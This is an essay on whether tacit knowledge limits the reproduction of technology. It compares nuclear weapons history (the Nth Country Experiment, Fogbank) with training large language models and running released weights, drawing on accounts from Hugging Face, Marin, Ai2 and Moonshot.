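MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that anyone reinventing the bomb would have advantages that its inventors lacked in 1942. The most important is that everyone now knows it can be done. The Soviet government ran only a modest research effort until the Americans used the bomb, and then made the work a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country could build a bomb without being a superpower. Later teams also knew which approaches had worked, so they could concentrate on one instead of pursuing several in parallel.

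The hydrogen bomb shows how much time this can save. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, partly because of doubts about whether early designs could work. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, though France took eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step than for the atomic bomb.

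Some of the relevant skill would also survive a halt in weapons work, because people use it in nuclear power stations and in other military and civilian industries. Equipment also improves, and by the mid-1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. A state content with a crude weapon might avoid much of the work earlier programmes had done. In a newspaper version of their argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi say South Africa did this to some extent.

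With these qualifications, the thesis is fairly modest. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a programme and gives others more time to notice it. They think disarmament would last only if nuclear materials were also controlled and governments no longer wanted the weapons. Ritchie (2023) develops this wider view in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He treats disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of that process.

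### A bomb from the library

An experiment that Livermore ran thirty years before MacKenzie and Spinardi published their article seems to contradict it. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. Managers called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. They expected it to last a year, but it took three. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, a weapons designer told Dobson and Selden at the end that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

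The managers guarded against passing on tacit knowledge by allowing the physicists to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer with a raised eyebrow. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that lack of access to nuclear material, not lack of know-how, held countries back.

That is too strong, because the three physicists had some of the benefit of experienced bomb designers' skill without meeting them. They had access to the laboratory's computers, and when they wanted a test, they could describe it in writing and receive results that the designers had calculated. James Frank, who edited the final report, also put the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

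More importantly, they built nothing. As Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 8* (2012) points out, designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the material, making the parts and assembling them without getting killed. The experiment assumed that its imaginary country had the necessary factories. One appendix put the cost of a plutonium complex at $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The design reportedly had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from, but the British and Soviet teams had also started with detailed descriptions, and most of their trouble came afterwards.

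The experiment does correct one part of the uninvention thesis. Three people without weapons experience produced a credible design, which makes Oppenheimer's guess that about half a dozen people could handle the theory more plausible than it looks beside a staff of 3,000. The three had twenty more years of published research to draw on and knew from the start that a bomb was possible. After a long halt, a few good physicists with a library could probably recover the theory, but they would need many other people to recover the manufacturing.

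### What happens to skill when work stops

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has made a different objection, that the skill behind nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties and changes form instead of vanishing. If so, it is misleading to imagine the technology disappearing with its last fifty designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews partly support his view, since machinists and production workers had skills that the designers lacked. Designers who can no longer test may also become better at interpreting old results and computer models.

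It is harder to tell whether the new skill does the same job. Some older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that confidence in the computer programs grew as senior colleagues left during the three-year voluntary halt in testing that began in 1958. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground test showed that designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. Without tests to expose the error, the programs had seemed more reliable than they were.

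Skill may also be built into a machine. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives an example from biology. A common technique for copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but now anyone with some training can do it on a commercial machine. Dennis doubts, however, that a bomb programme can come in a kit. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently offered Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but it is unclear who in Libya could have used it. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but a determined state with enough money and time will be difficult to stop.

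The best-documented loss of nuclear know-how involves Fogbank, a material whose composition and purpose are still secret. American plants made it for warheads in the 1980s, and the government closed the production facility in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". It had kept few records, and almost all the expert staff had retired or left.

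The agency knew this was a risk. It planned a new factory, small-scale trials in a surviving pilot plant and research on a substitute. But it soon dropped the substitute, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In March 2007 it found problems in its final batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was a year late. The cost came to $69 million. Solving the production problems took $22 million of that, and the rest went on the revived substitute and on keeping an idle assembly plant ready.

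The NNSA disputes that it forgot anything. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation republished as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that it had never lost the recipe, though the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. The Center blamed bad management. GAO's findings partly support this view. The new factory opened about a year late, which halved the time planned for relearning the process, and the NNSA had diverted money from the pilot plant for a while. Better management would probably have prevented the delay, but the agency needed time for relearning only because the recipe alone did not produce usable material. In the pilot plant, its staff found that certain techniques significantly affected the product's quality.

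The Fogbank case is evidence for Sims's view as well as for MacKenzie and Spinardi's. A lapse in one specialty delayed an entire weapon, after a gap much shorter than two generations. But the NNSA was making usable Fogbank again by the spring of 2008, about a year after the bad batches. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that the agency had only needed to give the work some emphasis. The agency could draw on laboratories and factories that had never closed, which a country would not have after a complete halt.

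### A bomb and a file

Much of the difficulty in these histories came from making physical things. Construction of the American plutonium reactors at Hanford employed 45,000 people at its peak. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and governments can restrict them too. But chips can be reused, while a test explosion uses up its plutonium. A company can train one model after another on the same chips and rent them out in between. Ai2 could price Olmo 3's training by the chip-hour because a market for chip time exists. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it.

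Each warhead is also a new manufacturing job. Batches of material differ, suppliers close and parts decay, so engineers must keep deciding whether a slightly different weapon is still the same weapon. This question doesn't arise for a weights file, because anyone can copy it exactly and check that every digit matches. A copy made in twenty years will be as good as the first. Nobody has to make the weights again, although the chips and software needed to run them will change, and keeping those compatible takes some skill.

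Practice also costs less in machine learning, because teams can do most of their experiments on small models. Nuclear tests were expensive and politically sensitive, and the explosion destroyed nearby instruments almost at once. A machine learning team can record almost anything and repeat the small runs that puzzle it. Before a very large run, though, the team has to predict the result from smaller ones, which takes some of the judgement that weapons designers used when deciding how far to trust their computer programs.

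Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China an actual bomb, but it broke the promise. If it had delivered the bomb, the Chinese could have exploded it once or taken it apart. Someone who downloads a model has the finished product, and people could keep running it even if everyone who trained it retired, as long as a copy and suitable hardware survived.

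Like Collins's laser study, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument could apply to rebuilding or advancing a model but has little bearing on running one. A gift of finished warheads would not have taught anyone to make Fogbank. Whether the skill of training models could be lost depends on whether people outside the original teams keep training their own. They would at least know from a working model that it can be done, and the same kind of knowledge helped every nuclear programme after the first.

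## The case that model-building skill stays with the original teams

People who train large models often describe their work much as Collins's physicists described theirs. Lewis Tunstall leads the post-training team at Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular website for sharing models. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, he warns that published research makes training look clean, and that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". On this view, a release gives outsiders the results of many judgements but not the ability to make them, so most outsiders, unlike the original team, can't build the next model.

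### An argument from practice

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a book-length account of how the company trained a small model, SmolLM3. It calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and predicts that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains one every year. Reading about someone else's run doesn't give a team this practice, and few organisations can afford many runs of their own. A new run also differs from earlier ones in size, data or hardware, so the team has to make many of the choices again.

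Schneider and Hauser (2024), in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, asked whether a state that stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails for a few months would have all it needed. Shawn Wang, one of the two podcast hosts they interviewed, thought it would not, because training very large models took hard-won expertise in managing clusters of chips. Some of that expertise, he said, was probably specific to the data centre that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. The other host, Alessio Fanelli, compared the thief to the Soviet semiconductor industry. He said a copier can reproduce much of the end product but has difficulty reproducing the process, and so soon falls behind again.

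Neither host had trained a frontier model, and Fanelli's guess that open models would do best at up to about 70 billion parameters now looks wrong, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. But Moonshot trained that model itself, so its success shows that there are more capable original teams than Fanelli expected. It doesn't show that people who download weights can manage without model-building skill.

Even adapting a model takes some skill that doesn't come with the files. Seger and colleagues write that after a release, people "with sufficient expertise and computing resources" can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. They expected fine-tuning to require less expertise over time.

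Skilled people have a motive to exaggerate how rare their skill is, and some weapons designers may have done so. Hugging Face's engineers have less reason to exaggerate, since they wrote the playbook to help others train models. They also give enough detail for a reader to see which judgements a training run requires.

### What small runs can predict

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 H100 chips for nearly a month. The engineers also ran more than 100 ablations, small trial runs that each change one thing. The ablations and debugging together took more than half as much computing as the main run.

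| Work on SmolLM3 | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 276,480 |
| Trial runs for pretraining | 69,120 |
| Trial runs for the later stages of pretraining | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 |

At the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, the trials and debugging would cost about $320,000 and the main run about $550,000. Someone who copies the finished recipe can skip most of the trials. According to Hugging Face, many successful projects start from a proven design and change little. The trials matter more to a team that wants to improve on the recipe.

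Such a team has to decide which small results will hold for a larger model. Hugging Face's engineers confidently reject a change that hurts a small model, but want a longer trial before they trust one that helps. This rule was not enough to choose an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of data. Two newer optimisers, Muon and AdEMAMix, beat the standard one, AdamW, in trials with a 1-billion-parameter model, but they often failed at 3 billion parameters, so the team used AdamW. The engineers later found a bug in their own software that may have caused the failures, though they have not confirmed this. A reader who copies their choice of AdamW may therefore be copying a decision that resulted from the bug.

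Ai2 had a different problem with small models. They often do no better than guessing on tests of maths and code, so their scores can't show which of two recipes is better. Ettinger and colleagues instead measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. They took the negative logarithm of that probability and divided it by the answer's length in bytes. This measure can improve well before the model starts getting answers right. They checked it on 25 small models of different sizes, then used it to choose data for Olmo 3. Other teams can now apply the same procedure without developing a feel for noisy scores.

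### Choosing the data

Hugging Face's engineers say that their biggest gains usually come from choosing data well, and that intuition is a poor guide. For example, training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they seem like ideal text. A published study recommended that code make up 25% of the data. When the engineers tried this, SmolLM3's scores on English tests fell significantly, so they settled on 10%. In earlier projects, automatic methods for setting the proportions had done no better than careful manual trials.

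Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, ran into the same problem while training a model with 8 billion parameters. The team took a mostly trained model and briefly continued its training, replacing about 30% of the usual web text with supposedly better sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. The model got better at predicting text like those sources but worse at general tasks. In its retrospective, the team suggests that ordinary web pages contain more material resembling test questions. The best result came from a mix of 70% ordinary text, 15% high-quality text and 15% FLAN, a collection of example tasks. With 30% FLAN and no high-quality text, the model did worse than with no change to the mix.

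When Marin's team chose data for the next stage of the real run, it left FLAN out anyway because FLAN's repetitive templates looked suspicious. Later it set the extra weight on some sources "more or less arbitrarily". Other teams can reuse the measurements and copy the final percentages, but they learn much less about when to overrule a small experiment, and the team itself might not be able to state a general rule.

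### When the loss jumps

During training, engineers watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It should fall fairly smoothly, but sometimes it jumps, and the engineers must decide whether the model will recover or the run is in danger.

Meta's OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2022, is the best-known early example, because Meta published its engineers' training logbook. A common response to a bad jump in the loss was then to go back to a saved copy, skip the batch of data that seemed responsible and restart. The textbook *Foundation Model Engineering* says this wasted millions of dollars in idle computing. It contrasts OPT-175B with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens without an irrecoverable jump or a return to an earlier copy. Engineers had learned to design models that were less likely to fail, so they needed less skill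 in rescuing them.

In the summer of 2025, the Marin team scaled up its 8-billion-parameter recipe to 32 billion. The loss jumped far more often than before, though it recovered quickly each time. The team asked outsiders what to do. According to Marin's retrospective on the 32-billion-parameter model, some said the run was doomed and others thought the jumps looked acceptable. The model was also well ahead of the 8-billion-parameter one for the same amount of computing, so the team kept going.

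The team tried several remedies. After about 56,000 steps, or updates to the weights, it lowered the limit on the size of the gradient, the signal that determines each update. At about 72,000 steps it began to limit the updates themselves. Luca Soldaini, one of Olmo 3's developers, suggested skipping unusually large updates, as Ai2's code did. These measures softened the jumps but did not stop them. The team also accidentally switched off one of the measures for a few thousand steps.

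By 80,000 steps the model had seen nearly 2.7 trillion tokens, and the jumps in the loss had become unmanageable. The team rebuilt the optimiser's record of recent updates, which helped for a few thousand steps. It then tried the Muon optimiser, but the loss eventually began to climb. Finally, it changed the model's architecture by adding QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers used to determine which earlier words are relevant to the next one. The team kept the existing weights and continued training. The loss rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and did not jump again.

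Ai2 and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm protected large models against such jumps, and the Marin team had considered using it from the start. But the team's 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable without it, and Meta seemed to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it too. The team had the relevant facts in writing but misjudged how much weight to give them. In its retrospective, the team blames "hubris" and says it should have tested QK-Norm earlier.

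This case supports the view that documents don't supply judgement, but it also shows the limits of expert judgement. The experienced people the Marin team could consult disagreed with each other, and Hugging Face admits that engineers don't fully understand why training becomes unstable. Some of what looks like missing skill is therefore knowledge that the original teams lack too. Now that Marin has published its account, the next team can include QK-Norm from the start.

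### Slow machines and a restart

SmolLM3's main training run slowed sharply within hours. The engineers traced part of the problem to storage. Their 24 terabytes of training data were on a system shared with other teams, and the system kept moving some of the data to slower storage. They then copied the full dataset to disks inside each machine. But this meant that replacing a broken machine required waiting an hour and a half for the data to copy, so they kept a spare machine with the data already loaded.

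The slowdowns continued. The engineers reproduced them on single machines, which ruled out faulty hardware. The only difference left between this run and the trials was its planned length. The program that fed data to the chips was building an index that grew with the number of steps, and the trials had been too short to expose the problem. The engineers switched to a program they had used for an earlier model.

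The speed was now fine, but the loss looked noisy. This reminded someone of a bug from a few years before, in which the software shuffled documents but not the passages within a batch. The new program had a similar fault. A newcomer could have found it eventually, but the team knew where to look because it remembered the earlier bug. Readers of the playbook now know where to look too, although they would still have to recognise the pattern in their own loss curve.

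The most expensive problem did not show up in the loss, which fell smoothly for two days after the team relaunched the run. But at about 1 trillion tokens, the model was scoring below where SmolLM2, with little more than half as many parameters, had been at the same point in its training. The engineers had tested nearly every other change since SmolLM2, so they suspected tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer of a model across several chips. They trained a smaller model with and without it, and the version with it did worse. The bug, which took a few lines of code to fix, was that the software used the same random seed on each chip, so parts of the model that should have started with independent random weights did not.

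They then had to decide whether to throw away 1 trillion tokens of training. They expected continuing to produce a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost, so they started again. The Marin team had faced a similar decision and kept its damaged model because an architectural change could still fix it. Hugging Face advises readers to consider how severe the problem is and what caused it. Those are the right questions, but Hugging Face gives no threshold for restarting.

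Released artifacts could have replaced some of the experience that Hugging Face relied on here. The engineers noticed the fault by comparing against copies of SmolLM2 they had saved partway through its training. Outsiders can do the same if a developer publishes such copies, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. But anyone who ran the software before the correction would have reproduced the bug.

Documents help less with unreliable machines, because another group's cluster will fail in different ways. Ettinger and colleagues report that a full sweep of learning rates for one stage of Olmo 3's post-training needed only about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

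### Which score to believe

Near the end of pretraining, teams usually lower the learning rate and add better data. When Marin first did this with its 32-billion-parameter model, the results were good except on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, where the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The obvious explanation was that the model was bad at maths, and it did do poorly on another maths test.

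Marin traced the low GSM8K score to a stranger cause. The training data had accidentally included the test questions, which would normally raise a score, but in a different format that left out the calculation tags used in the standard test. The model had learned the questions without the tags and did much worse when they appeared. The team had already corrected the program that prepared the data, but its cluster was still using an old stored copy. Nobody would have looked for this unless someone had found the low score implausible.

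The training loss also shifted suddenly near the end, while the loss on separate test text stayed steady. This suggested a problem with the order of the data, so the team replaced its shuffling method, which used little compute, with a better one. It then repeated the final stage with the new shuffle and different maths data. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the score on a programming test from 29.3 to 42.7. Because the team changed several things at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

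Engineers sometimes learn more from talking to a model than from its scores. That is how Hugging Face's team discovered that a bug had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the post-training data. In another project, a dataset that had seemed excellent produced a model that answered "How are you?" with equations. Once someone has seen these faults, it is easy to write checks for them.

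Teams can reasonably disagree about how good a trained model is. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that Marin's model tied overall with Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model on Marin's own set of tests. On Ai2's tests, Olmo 3 led by about 13 points in maths and 9 in code, while Marin was slightly ahead on a group of question-answering tasks. A group trying to rebuild either model would have to decide which of these results to match.

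### DeepSeek-R1 and the missing recipe

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a paper describing how it had trained the model. It did not publish the training code or data. Outsiders could run R1 immediately, but to rebuild it they would have to work out whatever the paper left out.

Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to reproduce part of this work, DeepSeek's distillation pipeline, in which smaller models learn from R1's outputs. Distillation passes on a model's behaviour but not the method that produced it, so outsiders could get reasoning models without first mastering the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used to develop R1's reasoning.

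Reinforcement learning is harder to copy from a description. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning without first showing the model examples of good answers. Hugging Face calls the usual algorithms notoriously tricky to implement, and warns that a tiny mistake in how a program scales its numbers can waste days of computing. Such a mistake can be hard to spot from a paper's equations, because the error may be only in the program. Working published code removes much of this difficulty, so the code DeepSeek withheld mattered even if its engineers had no skills they couldn't explain.

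By December 2025 Ai2 had published working code and data for training its own reasoning model. The model's results show how far an outside team could get in less than a year. The table compares Ai2's previous 32-billion-parameter model, its new one, and a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

| Test | Ai2's previous model | Olmo 3.1 Think | DeepSeek's distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
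| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 4.6 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 61.8 |

Ai2's previous model was not designed for long reasoning, so the size of the jump exaggerates how much the team learned. Ai2 also used its own recipe and base model, so it did not reproduce R1. The distilled model is an easier target than R1, which is about twenty times larger. Still, Ai2 reached a comparable level of reasoning without DeepSeek's code or data. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the first team can do this, but fits better with the weaker claim that only experienced teams can, since Ai2 had already trained and released several generations of models.

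### How much of the craft can become a rule

Ai2, Hugging Face and Marin have written down much of what they learned, including embarrassing mistakes that a journal article would normally omit. Some of these lessons are now built into the software. While training its 8-billion-parameter model, the Marin team saw the loss creep upwards when it should have been falling. Resetting the optimiser didn't help. After extensive measurements, the team found that the weights in the model's output layer were growing out of control, and fixed this by adding a small penalty. The penalty is now a single number in Marin's default settings, so anyone who copies them benefits from the investigation without having to repeat it.

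Scaling laws do something similar for larger decisions. These are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that predict how a bigger run will turn out. They rely on a simple estimate of the computing that training requires:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A team with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a larger model and more training data. The best-known answer comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which implies roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, while the study's estimate for a model of that size is about 3.7 trillion. An earlier scaling law, just as explicit, had favoured larger models with less data. The Chinchilla researchers found a flaw in its method, which had led teams that followed the law to use their computing inefficiently.

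There are also rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and Hugging Face explains how DeepSeek derived one. DeepSeek trained small models with many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the amount of data behind each update) and kept those that came very close to the lowest loss. When it plotted the best settings against the amount of computing on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line, which it could extend to larger runs. A fairly wide range of settings worked almost equally well, so a team that follows the line doesn't need an expert's sense of the exact value.

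Marin has published a rule of this kind with its Delphi models. The page for one of them, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, states that the learning rate should be proportional to (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is a reference length of 2.5 billion tokens. Making a run ten times as long therefore roughly halves the learning rate. A newcomer can apply the formula in seconds, whereas an engineer without one would have to guess or run more trials.

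A public forecast is a good test of such rules because the forecaster can't adjust it afterwards. In the spring of 2026, Marin's team predicted that a new 129-billion-parameter model, with 16 billion parameters active per token, would finish with a loss of 2.252. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reports that the model finished with a lower loss. By the formula above, the run used about a tenth as much computing as the pretraining of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, so it does not show that such forecasts would hold for the largest runs.

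Rules like these leave the choice of goal open. SmolLM3 had about 3,700 training tokens per parameter, far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Hugging Face wanted a model small enough to run on phones, and accepted less efficient training because the finished model would take less compute to use. It chose the size by looking at competing models and based the amount of training data on how many chips it could get for a month. The team could use a scaling law to estimate how much extra training compute this choice would take, but still had to judge whether such a model was worth making.

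The loss can also mislead. Wikipedia is easier to predict than web pages, so a model trained on it has a lower loss without necessarily being more capable. SmolLM3's loss kept falling while the bug in its starting weights was holding it back. A scaling law fitted to runs that all contained the same bug would probably make the resulting loss look normal.

With good software and written records, a very small team can now do work that once seemed to need a large one. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough chips could pretrain a model like Llama 3. Marin came close to showing this in practice. On most days a single researcher kept its 32-billion-parameter run going while, according to the Google Open Source Blog, working mostly on other Marin projects. The post partly advertises Google's chips, but Marin's retrospective documents the run in enough detail to make the account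 credible.

That researcher had more than documents to work from, however. The team had already trained the 8-billion-parameter model and built much of its own software. Its retrospective thanks six people by name for advice about the jumps in loss, and mentions many others who helped privately. The person who advised Marin on skipping bad updates worked at Ai2, which was training a competing model of the same size. Collins's laser builders similarly relied on the telephone for advice.

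## The case that released weights carry the capability with them

Marin's engineers needed months of work and advice from a rival to make a model that anyone can now download. People who think released weights carry the capability consider this difference decisive. A paper or circuit diagram describes a device that the reader still has to build, whereas a weights file is the working device.

The weights and the program that runs them are both files, so anyone with exact copies and suitable chips should get answers as good as the maker's. They don't need the maker's skill in choosing data and rescuing training runs, because the training is already done.

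### A model as information and as a tool

In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Toby Shevlane argues that a model is both information and a tool. People can store and copy it like other information, and on the right computer they can use it to write a poem or sort people into groups. Researchers publish models partly so that others can check their results, because "the best description of the model is the model itself". Anyone who receives that description already has the working tool, whereas in most sciences they would still have to build it.

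Shevlane compares two decisions by OpenAI. The company published the weights of GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and could not take any of them back. It kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let people send prompts to it, so it could still cut off a user. Microsoft chose a middle option for its chatbot DialoGPT, publishing most of the model but leaving out the code for retrieving replies because it worried that some would be offensive. Shevlane thought this a poor safeguard, since a determined user could find substitute code online. The weights, unlike this generic code, were hard to replace.

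This argument leaves little room for tacit knowledge. Shevlane uses "information" and "knowledge" interchangeably and contrasts both with tools, but a skilled engineer's judgement is neither a file nor a machine. He accepts that few groups could train GPT-3 themselves, though he attributes this mostly to the cost of computing, which one estimate put at about $5 million.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, gives skill a larger role. It compares stealing a model's weights with stealing the methods behind it. The weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", because they can be run or fine-tuned without more research. A stolen method can improve many later models, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from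 human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

The RAND report drew on a workshop with 20 experts and a literature search, which dealt with how to protect methods and did not test how quickly a thief could get a model running. The report also lists techniques for running models faster and more cheaply among the methods a company might want to protect. If those techniques are worth stealing, a thief with only the weights lacks something useful.

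Even when two people have identical copies of a model's weights, their software may turn the same conversation into different prompts, do the arithmetic differently or cost too much to run.

### Fitting a trillion parameters into one server

To answer prompts at a reasonable speed, an operator normally has to fit all the weights into the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. The space needed is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by 8 to convert bits into bytes. For a model of a trillion parameters at 4 bits each:

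1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes = 500 GB

*Born To Be Agentic* describes a real model of about this size, Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025. A server with eight 80 GB H100 chips has 640 GB of memory, so it can hold the 4-bit weights with 140 GB to spare. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights would take 1,000 GB and would not fit. The newer Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take 1,400 GB even at 4 bits and would need three such servers.

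The operator uses most of the spare 140 GB for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for each token that the model needs again for every later token. The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users. If each conversation needed 1 GB, the server could handle at most 140 at once. In practice it would handle fewer, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and the software needs some memory too.

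Two servers have more memory for caches if they split one copy of the weights than if each holds a full copy. With two full copies, they have a combined 280 GB left for caches. With one copy split across both, they have 1,280 − 500 = 780 GB. A large operator can therefore serve many more users per chip than a small one. But chips in different machines then have to exchange data for every token, and much of the skill in serving lies in keeping them from sitting idle while they wait for that data.

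Few operators write their own software to run released weights. vLLM and SGLang are free programs that load a model's weights and answer requests. OpenAI's documentation for *gpt-oss*, two open-weight models it released in August 2025, gives a single vLLM command that downloads the smaller model and starts a server.

When a message arrives, the software applies the model's chat template, a short script that comes with the weights. The template joins the conversation into one text, with markers that show who is speaking, and the software converts this text into tokens. The chips process the whole prompt and fill the cache in the prefill phase, then produce the reply one token at a time in the decode phase. The software picks each token at random according to the model's predicted probabilities, and settings such as temperature control how often it picks less likely tokens. If the model writes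 a tool call, a request to run a search or another program, a parser extracts it from the text.

An operator can start the server without understanding any of these steps, which is good evidence that weights carry the capability. But a mistake in almost any step will make the answers worse without stopping the server.

### The same weights in different hands

Soon after Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, users complained about its tool calls. Moonshot found that the results depended heavily on which company hosted the model, and began publishing comparisons. It sent each host 4,000 requests and compared the replies with those from its own service, according to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

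One measure, called F1, captures whether the host's copy called a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's. Precision is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host's copy also made:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Because the replies are partly random, even Moonshot's own service averaged 84% when the company tested it repeatedly on the September version of K2. Moonshot therefore accepted any score above 80%, and 12 of the 14 outside entries met that threshold. The worst, Nebius, scored 50.6% and made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's service.

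Another measure is the share of tool calls that followed the required format. The table shows some results from 15 November 2025 for the September version and for K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before answering.

| Host or software | K2, September version | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
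| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

Several outsiders matched Moonshot, so running the weights well did not require the people who made them. But a host that did well with one model did not always do well with another. On the same day, DeepInfra formatted every tool call correctly with one version of K2 and got about one in eight wrong with the other. For the September version, four hosts scored within a few points of plain vLLM and SGLang, which suggests that they were running the free software with few changes.

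vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer traced some of the causes. On Moonshot's service, K2 made nearly 1,300 valid tool calls in the test. On vLLM, the same weights made 218. The biggest fault was in the prompt. For security reasons, vLLM passed a chat template only the options that the template's code openly declared, and K2's did not declare the option that adds a marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model often carried on the user's text instead of answering it.

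The engineer also found that vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, which K2's template printed into the prompt as stray text. A third fault involved the labels for tool calls. Moonshot's format was "functions.search:2", but the model tended to copy shortened labels such as "search:0" if earlier messages contained them. vLLM's parser could not read the shortened labels and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's own service never had this problem because it automatically rewrote old labels before passing them to the model.

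After Moonshot changed the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. In most of the remaining errors, the model called tools the user had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to such a call. vLLM had no equivalent, and the two teams began working on one.

Collins would probably call the label-rewriting step relational tacit knowledge. Moonshot's engineers could explain it as soon as someone asked, but people running K2 on other software had no reason to ask until the calls failed. The engineer worked with Moonshot to solve the problem, so this case doesn't show how long an outsider would have taken alone. But anyone could inspect the faulty prompts, and the engineer had found the main fault before Moonshot fixed it.

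OpenAI's gpt-oss models had similar trouble. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the larger one on AIME 2025, a 30-question competition maths test, 32 times on each host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported median scores of 93.3% on six hosts, 83.3% on Amazon, 80% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% on CompactifAI.

Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so every request ran at medium effort instead of high. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure's score was also 93.3%. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models and claimed in a press release that they kept their original accuracy. Compression changes the weights, so its low score is poor evidence about exact copies. Willison had no explanation for Amazon's result. Durner notes in *AI inference provider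 performance inconsistencies* that Amazon also trailed the leading host on two other tests, by 6.3 and 4.9 points, and that a different host led each time.

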